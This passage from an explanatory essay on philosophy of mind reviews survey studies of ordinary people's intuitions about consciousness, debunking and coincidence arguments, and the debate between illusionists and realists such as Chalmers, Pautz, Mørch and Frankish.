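Chalmers also rejects the inference from the robot results to the claim that ordinary people lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness. He thinks ordinary mental words have both a functional sense and a felt one. "Seeing red" can mean picking up information about colour, which a robot that sorts boxes does, or it can mean having an experience. "Pain" is more likely to suggest the felt sense. He made this point in 1996 and says it predicts what Sytsma and Machery found. The philosophers' answers give him some support. Philosophers certainly have the concept, yet they too were more willing to say that the robot saw red than that it felt pain, so a difference between the two answers can't show by itself that someone lacks the concept.

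Asking about "experiencing red" may not remove the ambiguity. In *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical*, Sytsma and Fischer studied how people use the word "experience" and found that outside academic writing it mostly refers to knowledge, sources of knowledge or public events. A participant might easily take "experiencing red" to mean encountering something red. The finding is also awkward for realists who claim that phenomenal consciousness is an everyday notion, because philosophers usually regard "experience" as the best candidate for an everyday English word for it.

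Later surveys suggest that people's answers depend on what they are attending to. Reuter reports that people group felt states such as pain more closely with dreaming and vivid imagining than with seeing colours or hearing sounds. He suggests that they may think of colour as something felt when they consider a colourful dream, but not a colourful object. The robot stories are about a coloured box, so people reading them may be less likely to think of colour as something felt.

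Wyrwa thinks the method is too narrow, because seeing red and feeling pain have more in common than being felt. For example, both happen automatically and provide information that could matter for survival. A proper test would cover every kind of state that philosophers call phenomenal, including emotions, thoughts and mental images, and compare them with mental states that nobody feels. None of the sixteen papers Wyrwa reviewed covered the full range, so he concludes that nobody yet knows whether ordinary people have the concept.

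### Asking people about pain and the brain

In 2021, Díaz published four studies that avoided this dispute by asking about the problem intuitions directly. He chose pain as the experience most likely to provoke them, and recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

In the first study, 58 people read that pain always involves activity in a particular brain region, and that where in the region the activity occurs determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. Of these people, 81% agreed that this activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 79% agreed that the feeling of pain "is just" this activity. They also read a matching story about water and H<sub>2</sub>O, a comparison that philosophers have used to argue that pain is special, and agreed with the corresponding claims to about the same extent.

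Since the story might have pushed people towards agreeing, Díaz gave 64 other participants the full story, half of it or none of it. The amount they read made no significant difference, and 81% and 77% agreed with the two statements about pain. This time, though, participants agreed more strongly about water than about pain.

For the third study, Díaz rewrote the story to encourage problem intuitions. He told 60 people that pain is subjective and brain activity objective, that people have debated the relationship for centuries, and that it is still controversial whether the two are the same thing. Agreement fell to 47% for the claim that brain activity fully explains pain and 57% for the claim that pain is just brain activity. Díaz and two other readers then examined the reasons people gave for rejecting the second claim. They counted 15 people who thought pain was more than brain activity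 and 15 who doubted the science, including four who fell in both groups. The readers often disagreed about how to classify the answers, and Díaz warns against drawing strong conclusions from them.

In the fourth study, 119 people rated statements on both sides of the issue, and Díaz combined their ratings into one score. By this measure, 41% leaned towards the problem intuitions, 48% leaned away from them and 11% were exactly in the middle. People who thought the science in the story was good or complete tended to have weaker problem intuitions. Participants' scores on a reasoning test and on a questionnaire about attending to their own feelings made no significant difference. Díaz concludes that problem intuitions are not widespread, and that people who have them are reacting to the state of the science rather than to consciousness.

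His figures support a weaker conclusion about how common the intuitions are. After he drew attention to the philosophical issue, between 41% and 53% of participants sided with the problem intuitions, depending on the study and the question. The statement closest to the hard problem was that the brain activity "cannot explain what is like to feel pain". Its average rating was 4.33 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly towards agreement. But people also leaned slightly towards agreeing that the activity fully explains the properties of pain, perhaps because they were thinking of pain as a condition of the body when they answered that question. Reuter describes a survey in which 70% said that a wounded soldier who feels nothing during a battle is in pain but doesn't feel it. Díaz replies that his own story mentioned only felt properties, and that in the first study people answered much the same way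 when he asked about the *feeling* of pain.

The later results also fit Chalmers's 2018 prediction that explanatory intuitions would be somewhat more common than metaphysical ones. In the third and fourth studies, people were more reluctant to say that brain activity explains pain than to say that pain is brain activity. Chalmers expected the most robust intuitions to concern Mary and swapped colours, which Díaz did not test.

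Díaz's claim about what causes the intuitions is less secure. People who already believe that pain can't be brain activity might well give a study low marks because it seems to reduce pain to brain activity. He looked for signs of this by checking whether acquaintance with experience, as measured by the questionnaire, explained the link between people's ratings of the science and their intuitions, but it did not. However, the questionnaire included statements that being in touch with one's emotions is essential and that one can feel close to someone in silence. Someone could agree with both without ever having thought about the qualities of experience.

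### Exact physical copies

Other researchers have come close to asking whether people think zombies are possible. In a 2015 experiment that Reuter describes, Matthias Forstmann and Pascal Burgmer told adults that a machine had produced a perfect copy of a hamster. Participants were less confident that the copy had the original's mental attributes, such as fear of a particular laboratory intern, and their average rating fell by 1.15 points on a seven-point scale. The average remained above the midpoint, however, and the researchers did not analyze feelings separately from knowledge.

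In 2021, Sytsma and Snater asked people to imagine that scientists had made an exact physical duplicate of them, including their brain. On average, participants were close to neutral about whether it would feel pain when injured (4.25 out of 7) or dream (3.98). Reuter sees this as quite strong support for intuitive dualism, but notes that the researchers did not ask about the duplicate's physical attributes. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether participants thought a perfect copy might lack feelings or doubted that the copying would work. Still, the answers make it harder to believe that most people firmly identify pain with brain activity, because anyone who did should expect a duplicate with the same brain activity to feel pain.

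### Intuitions that people overrule

A person can have an intuition and still reject it. Chalmers cites a survey of professional philosophers that he and David Bourget published in 2014, in which 56% endorsed physicalism about the mind and 27% endorsed non-physicalism. In the same survey, 36% said zombies were conceivable but not possible, 23% said they were possible and 16% said they were inconceivable. (Chalmers's footnote says "impossible" for the 23%, which must be a slip.) So 59% thought zombies were conceivable, more than twice as many as endorsed non-physicalism. Many philosophers are evidently drawn to the thought experiment but do not accept the dualist conclusion.

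The same may be true of Díaz's participants. Someone who agrees that pain is just brain activity might be deferring to the neuroscientists in the story while still finding the claim odd. This could explain why agreement dropped so far when Díaz changed the wording, but participants might equally have had no settled view and followed whatever hint they were given. Chalmers admits that people who reject one of these claims may not always have an underlying intuition. Since intuitions in his sense are dispositions, a hidden one should show up under some conditions. Until researchers specify and test those conditions, they can't use hidden intuitions to explain away unfavourable answers.

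In his second reply to the commentaries, which Díaz quotes, Chalmers says that "a good majority of people" tend to report problem intuitions, though he commits himself only to those in today's Western societies who are inclined to reflect. Díaz found that more reflective people were no more likely to have the intuitions, but this counts only slightly against the narrower claim because of how he measured reflection. He used four trick questions, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. Avoiding the tempting answer, "first", takes care but no thought about experience.

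### Why variation matters to realists

Irvine (2019), in *Explaining variation within the meta-problem*, argues that if some people lack the intuitions, many of the proposed explanations are in doubt. Chalmers and others appeal to basic features of perception and introspection that all normal humans presumably share. The more basic the feature, the harder it is to explain why anyone would lack the intuitions. Irvine thinks it unlikely that people without them have radically different cognitive systems. She would instead explain the variation by "shallow" factors that differ from person to person, such as styles of thinking, academic commitments and biases in how people select information.

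Kammerer objected that if the intuitions depended on shallow factors, people should find it easier to gain or lose them, but some people keep them however many illusionist arguments they hear. Irvine replied that by "shallow" she means only that a factor varies across the population. Values, for example, vary from person to person but may be very hard to change.

The argument especially challenges realists, who want our judgments about consciousness to reflect what consciousness is like. If consciousness is the main source of the intuitions, it is hard to see how a conscious person could lack them, but if shallow factors are the main source, the intuitions are less closely connected to consciousness. Illusionists don't need this connection, although some of them would have to give up explanations based on universal mechanisms.

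Irvine adds that people differ in how seriously they take the intuitions they have. Realists need to explain why some people with supposedly accurate intuitions become illusionists, and illusionists need to explain why others find the same intuitions so important.

A realist could reply that consciousness gives everyone the disposition, while education and temperament determine whether they act on it. That reply works only if people who say they have no such intuitions have hidden ones, which the surveys have not established.

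Ozdemir (2022) goes further in *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses*, arguing that only a minority of people have these intuitions. He asks realists why anyone should believe in phenomenal consciousness when it has so little intuitive support, and calls this the reverse meta-problem. It is a serious challenge to philosophers who defend realism as common sense, but much less so to those who say they are directly aware of their own experiences, since they do not need a majority to agree.

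## Does explaining the belief in consciousness undermine it?

Realists would face another challenge even if everybody shared the problem intuitions. If someone worked out exactly why people believe they are conscious, and consciousness played no part in the explanation, it would be hard to see why anyone should keep trusting the belief.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. It tries to show that a belief is unjustified because one can explain its origin independently of what it is about. Richard Joyce, for example, argued in 2006 that moral beliefs are unjustified because evolutionary pressures produced them. Chalmers thinks the best arguments for illusionism are of this kind, but he knew of little explicit discussion of them. In 2018 he therefore wrote one out:

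1. Some correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, those beliefs are unjustified.
3. Our beliefs about consciousness are therefore unjustified.

The conclusion that belief in consciousness is unjustified falls short of illusionism, since an unjustified belief can still be true, but anyone who accepted it would have little reason to remain a realist. *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (Chalmers 2020), a self-contained reply to the symposium, returns to such arguments. Chalmers had already offered three replies to them in 2018, none of which denies that the meta-problem has a solution.

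One reply to the debunking argument relies on Chalmers's view that beliefs about consciousness are partly made up of consciousness itself. A solution to the meta-problem would then explain people's intuitions but not these beliefs, and only beliefs can be justified or unjustified. This reply is unlikely to persuade an illusionist, because a zombie would express the same conviction in the same words. The consciousness in the realist's belief therefore doesn't seem to explain why the realist is convinced.

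Chalmers also questions whether the causes of these beliefs determine whether they are justified. In his view, people's acquaintance with their experiences justifies their belief that they have those experiences. The belief would then remain justified even if it could be fully explained without giving consciousness any causal role, provided that the processes involved didn't interfere with acquaintance. But his own solution to the meta-problem relies on a *sense* of acquaintance, which a system might have without being acquainted with anything. Such a system would defend its belief in the same way, so the reply can't help anyone who doubts that they are actually acquainted with their experiences.

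Matt Duncan nevertheless develops a similar idea in *How You Know You're Conscious* (2023). According to its abstract on PhilArchive, we can know that consciousness exists even if the debunking arguments are sound. The paper's subtitle, *Illusionism and Knowledge of Things*, suggests that he has in mind something like knowing a person or a place rather than a fact.

### Four kinds of independence

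Finally, Chalmers replies that "independent" has several meanings, and no single one makes both premises plausible. His example is our beliefs about tables, which nobody expects brain science to debunk.

| Kind of independence | What it would mean for consciousness | Does it hold for tables? |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The explanation does not mention consciousness. | Yes. One can explain a belief about a table by describing only the brain. |
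| Modal | Everything in the explanation could have existed without consciousness. | Yes. The same brain processes could occur with no table present. |
| Causal | Consciousness has no effect on the processes in the explanation. | No. Tables normally cause our beliefs about them. |
| Constitutive | Consciousness neither makes up anything in the explanation nor consists of anything in it. | Not always. An explanation from physics may describe the particles that make up the table. |

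A solution to the meta-problem guarantees only descriptive independence. Someone who thinks zombies are possible must also accept modal independence. But beliefs about tables can be justified even when both hold, so the second premise needs a stronger kind of independence, perhaps causal and constitutive independence together. Solving the meta-problem would not establish either one.

This seems the best of the three replies, because an illusionist can accept the point about tables without accepting anything about consciousness. But epiphenomenalists, who think that consciousness has no effects, have to rely on one of the other two. They accept causal independence, and if they also deny that brain processes and experiences constitute each other, they accept constitutive independence too.

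### The coincidence argument

Chalmers thinks that any of these replies can block the debunking argument, but he admits that some discomfort remains. So much of the process by which people come to believe in consciousness seems to work without it that its existence begins to look like a stroke of luck. He turns this into a second argument:

1. Some explanation of our intuitions about consciousness is independent of consciousness.
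2. If so, and if the intuitions are correct, it is a coincidence that they are correct.
3. It is not a coincidence.
4. The intuitions are therefore incorrect.

Only the point about the meaning of "independent" still applies to this argument. The argument concerns intuitions, so the reply that consciousness is part of our *beliefs* about it doesn't help. The reply that acquaintance justifies those beliefs doesn't help either, because the argument doesn't involve justification.

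A dualist could answer that laws of nature link brain processes to experiences, so the match between intuitions and experiences is no accident. But then it seems lucky that those laws hold. Under different laws, the same brains might have produced the same talk about consciousness with no experience at all, or with pleasure in place of pain. Chalmers quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complained in 2008 that, on Chalmers's theory, a physical process produces philosophy papers about consciousness for no valid reason, and the papers are right "by a separate and additional miracle".

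### Giving consciousness a part in the process

Chalmers's preferred answer is realizationism, the view that consciousness itself carries out the processes behind our judgments about it. He is drawn to a version in which experience plays the underlying causal role whenever information is available for reasoning and report. If experience really is simple and special, that might then be why people's introspective models represent it that way.

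He admits that it is difficult to find exactly the right role for consciousness. If it collapses the quantum wave function, for example, it only selects one of several possible branches. A person who says "I am conscious" in that branch would arguably have said it in many of the others, so the collapse doesn't seem to explain the remark. Even if consciousness does carry out the relevant processes, perhaps something else could have, and it still seems lucky that nothing else does.

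Hedda Hassel Mørch's view might remove this luck. In *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, she holds that experiences necessarily have certain effects because of how they feel. On her view, pain makes people try to avoid it because it feels bad, and nothing that felt that way could have had a different power.

Mørch's main argument appeals to what we can conceive. One billiard ball pushes another away, but we can easily imagine it having the power to pass straight through instead. We can imagine pain that has no power to make anyone do anything. But she argues that if pain does have such a power, we can't conceive of it making people seek it out or leaving them indifferent, unless they have another motive, such as avoiding a worse pain later.

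To extend this to the meta-problem, she borrows an idea from Harold Langsam, who thinks the beliefs an experience causes depend on where we direct our attention. When someone attends to a tomato, their experience of red makes them believe the tomato is red. When they attend to the experience, it makes them believe that the experience exists and has a particular quality. If that quality seems very different from what they believe physical things are like, they will be puzzled. And if experience *had* to produce these beliefs when people attended to it, their truth would not be a coincidence.

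Mørch admits that this is less convincing than her example of pain. She can't clearly conceive of someone attending to an experience of red without coming to believe in it, but she doesn't find this as plainly inconceivable as painful feelings that attract people. Her view also seems to explain only mental effects, while problem reports involve movements of the mouth. Pain might have to make people *try* to pull their hand from a fire, but it doesn't follow that the hand moves.

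Mørch must also show that nothing without experience could cause the same intuitions. The only way she sees to do this is to deny that anything without experience has causal powers. The result is a form of panpsychism, the view that some kind of experience exists throughout the physical world, which she already defends for other reasons. A realist who rejects panpsychism could still use her view to explain why experiences produce true beliefs about themselves, but would have to allow that something else might have produced the same beliefs in a zombie.

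Adam Pautz doubts that the stronger version can work, especially for someone who, like Chalmers, treats what we can conceive as a guide to what is possible. Pautz says in *Consciousness and Coincidence* (2020) that we can conceive of something unrelated to experience carrying out the same processes, in which case we would all have been zombies. Mørch would answer that we have no positive conception of such a thing, because the only causal powers we can positively conceive of are those of experiences. Pautz's objection therefore depends largely on whether we understand what we are imagining when we imagine a zombie's brain at work.

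### Oranges that taste rotten

Pautz agrees that realists face a problem about coincidence but thinks Chalmers has misidentified its source. Chalmers suggests that the sense of luck remains as long as the brain processes behind our reports could have occurred without consciousness, a condition called modal independence. According to Pautz, modal independence is neither sufficient nor necessary for a serious problem.

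To show that it isn't sufficient, he imagines that experiences are identical to certain carbon-based brain states. Creatures with silicon brains could then carry out the same computations and make the same reports without having experiences. But they would have their own silicon states, and their beliefs about those states would be as reliable and justified as our beliefs about ours. On this theory, the fact that we have experiences and they don't amounts to our being made of carbon, which isn't miraculous.

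Pautz thinks a serious problem arises from three assumptions. The first is that experiences are distinct from physical states and from the functions those states perform. The second is that experiences give people reasons by their nature, as pain gives a reason to want it to stop. The third is that the physical world is causally closed, so nothing non-physical affects what the brain does.

Eating an orange produces brain activity that makes people eat more, along with a sweet taste that gives them a reason to want more. Eating rotten flesh produces brain activity that makes them recoil, along with a disgusting taste that gives them a reason to stop. If different laws had linked brain activity to experience, oranges might have tasted like rotten flesh. People would still have eaten them eagerly and said they tasted great, because the taste has no effect on the brain.

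Our experiences seem to give us reasons for what our brains make us do. For example, the brain state that makes someone say "I'm conscious of red" comes with an experience that gives them a reason to believe it. But if the laws linking brain states to experiences had been different, everyone might have felt only a lukewarm sensation all over, while still describing colours and sorting them by similarity. Pautz asks why the actual laws match our experiences so well to what we say and do, and calls this the normative harmony problem.

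This also explains why he thinks modal independence isn't required. Some physicalists hold that experiences are distinct from brain states but follow from them with absolute necessity, so our brain processes could not have occurred without our experiences. But they still need to explain why each brain state necessitates an experience that suits the behaviour it causes, because the necessity alone doesn't explain this match.

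The problem disappears if one rejects any of the three assumptions. Dualists who think experience affects the brain can say that people eat oranges *because* they taste good. A theorist who identifies experiences with brain states can say that a sensation is bad only because people are disposed to avoid it, so it is no surprise that they avoid bad sensations. Pautz rejects the second answer because he finds it obvious that some experiences are bad in themselves, but he has no good solution of his own.

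His version is better because it identifies a pattern that needs explaining, whereas Chalmers mostly describes a feeling of luck. It also gives Mørch's view a clearer purpose, since on her account people avoid pain because it feels bad, and that same feeling gives them a reason to avoid it. In *Phenomenal Powers*, a later draft, Mørch makes her own harmony argument, claiming that her view best explains regularities of this kind.

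Pautz doesn't think illusionism solves the problem either. If an illusion of pain gives people a reason to avoid it, one can still ask why that reason matches their behaviour. He also doubts that any reductive theory could explain how people represent themselves as conscious if nothing has ever been conscious and no one can define consciousness in other terms.

### The illusionist reply

Illusionists regard realists' trouble with these arguments as evidence against realism. In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) asks whether anything would remain to be explained if we could explain all our intuitions about consciousness in topic-neutral terms. Realists think that consciousness itself would remain. Frankish replies that they then face a "hard meta-problem" of explaining what could justify their continued confidence that it exists. He thinks an answer would require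 extravagant metaphysics, probably either a non-physical soul-like substance or some mysterious inner subjectivity. He finds it much simpler to conclude that the meta-problem is the only problem consciousness poses.

This is a strong challenge to anyone whose only evidence for consciousness is their inclination to believe in it. But realists like Chalmers think their evidence is the experience itself, and explaining an inclination to believe in something doesn't remove other evidence for it. Frankish can fairly ask how they know they have this other evidence, and they can answer only by appealing to acquaintance.

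Dennett hoped that scientific progress would eventually make the argument unnecessary. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018), he says that researchers should ask what happens after some content reaches consciousness. He thought that pursuing this "hard question" would lead to a theory of how the brain produces people's convictions about consciousness, and would dissolve the hard problem in the process. In his symposium commentary, *Welcome to Strong Illusionism* (2019), he wrote that Chalmers underestimates the possibility that an answer would make the meta-problem "evaporate" too, according to the abstract on PhilArchive.

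Dennett's question is worth researching, since much of what a conscious state does happens after it arises. But an answer would describe more of the functions that Chalmers counts among the easy problems. It would dissolve the hard problem only if nothing beyond those functions needed explaining, which is the point in dispute.

### Why weak illusionism isn't enough

Many illusionists prefer weak illusionism, but Chalmers thinks it leaves the hard problem unsolved, since people can be wrong about their experiences and still have them. He also considers an illusionist who says that consciousness is real, but only in the sense that something in the brain causes our reports about it. This would dissolve the hard problem, because finding the cause of those reports is an easy problem. But Chalmers argues that this view amounts to strong illusionism. As he argued against analytic functionalists,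 our ordinary concept of experience isn't functional, so an illusionist who accepts only such a cause is saying that nothing fits the ordinary concept.

Another option is that the concept of consciousness refers to ordinary brain states, such as perception or attention, which introspection misdescribes. Chalmers regards this as a familiar form of materialism with familiar difficulties. He accepts that these disputes are partly verbal, since the theorists may agree about what the brain contains and differ only over which part to call consciousness.

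Kenneth Williford disagrees that the milder view, weak illusionism, is too weak. His commentary, *Headlessness without Illusions* (2020), builds on Armstrong's comparison with the headless woman. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, a version of weak illusionism can explain the problem intuitions and undermine Chalmers's most important arguments against rival forms of materialism, while still holding that experience is real. If that is right, opponents of the hard problem need not deny that anyone is conscious. Chalmers could still reply, as he does to other weak illusionists, that even if Williford has explained the intuitions, he has not explained experience.

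### The argument from pain

If only strong illusionism can dissolve the hard problem, it matters whether the view is coherent. Some philosophers think it isn't, because an illusion is itself an experience. Chalmers replies that an illusionist can treat the illusion as a false judgment, which need not involve any experience. For example, people can wrongly judge that they see detail at the edges of their vision without experiencing that detail.

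Chalmers thinks strong illusionism is coherent but false, because people sometimes feel pain, and nobody ever would if strong illusionism were true. He compares this to G.E. Moore's argument for an external world, in which Moore pointed to his own hands.

An illusionist might answer that people do feel pain in a functional sense, because their brains register damage and act to stop it. Chalmers replies that pain obviously *feels* like something. Anyone who grants this must explain why the brain's processing comes with that feeling, which is the hard problem again. He thinks a consistent strong illusionist should admit to denying something that seems undeniable.

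The usual objection is that the argument begs the question, since it assumes what illusionists deny. Chalmers imagines an exchange between a realist and an illusionist. The realist says that the existence of pain is more obvious than any philosophical theory. The illusionist answers that obvious claims can be false, and that illusionism predicts people will find this one obvious. The realist accepts the prediction but says that the evidence against illusionism is the pain itself, not that people find it obvious. The illusionist doesn't accept that there is any such evidence. Chalmers admits that the illusionist has the more interesting side, but he still thinks the realist is right.

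An argument begs the question when the only support for one of its premises already assumes the conclusion, not merely when an opponent rejects that premise. Kammerer (2022), in *How can you be so sure?*, argues that defenders of Chalmers's premise cannot claim it has the support the argument needs without begging the question against illusionism. A longer version of the abstract, on Closer To Truth's page *Kammerer's Introspective Illusionism*, adds that the argument may instead be "dialectically irrelevant".

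That criticism seems right about the argument's power to persuade. Chalmers has conceded that the obviousness of pain doesn't count against illusionism, because illusionism predicts it. That leaves pain itself as the evidence, and only people who already believe in felt pain will accept that they have this evidence. But this doesn't mean realists should give up their belief. If people are acquainted with their pain, they have excellent evidence that it exists, even if they can't use that evidence to persuade an illusionist.

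Pautz shares Chalmers's initial reaction that we are sometimes certain of having an experience, but he has trouble explaining this certainty. Acquaintance with the experience doesn't seem to be enough. People in another possible world might be acquainted with the redness of a tomato, but strong, misleading arguments that colours are illusions should still make them less confident that anything red was there. If all truths about a person's experience were automatically part of their evidence, people would also be certain of obscure facts, such as how many times louder one sound seems than another. Pautz concludes that the certainty may have no explanation, or that people may not be entitled to it. He would reject illusionism either way, partly because he thinks it doesn't help with the problems it is supposed to solve.

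Since then, philosophers on both sides have tried to settle the matter by analysing the idea of experience. Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, argues against strong illusionism without relying on empirical evidence. She also thinks the view undermines its supporters' own moral concerns. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, argues that realism is incoherent. He distinguishes having an experience from being aware of it and knowing what it is like, and examines four pictures of consciousness that a realist might adopt.

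Many realists would answer that an experience is exactly as it appears to the person who has it. In *The Realist Dilemma*, Beghetto calls this thesis "No-Gap" and argues that refuting illusionism is harder than most realists suppose. Chalmers can't rely on an unrestricted version of No-Gap, because he thinks people are wrong about how much detail their visual experience contains. He needs only the narrower claim that nobody can seem to themselves to be in pain while feeling nothing, but strong illusionists reject that claim.
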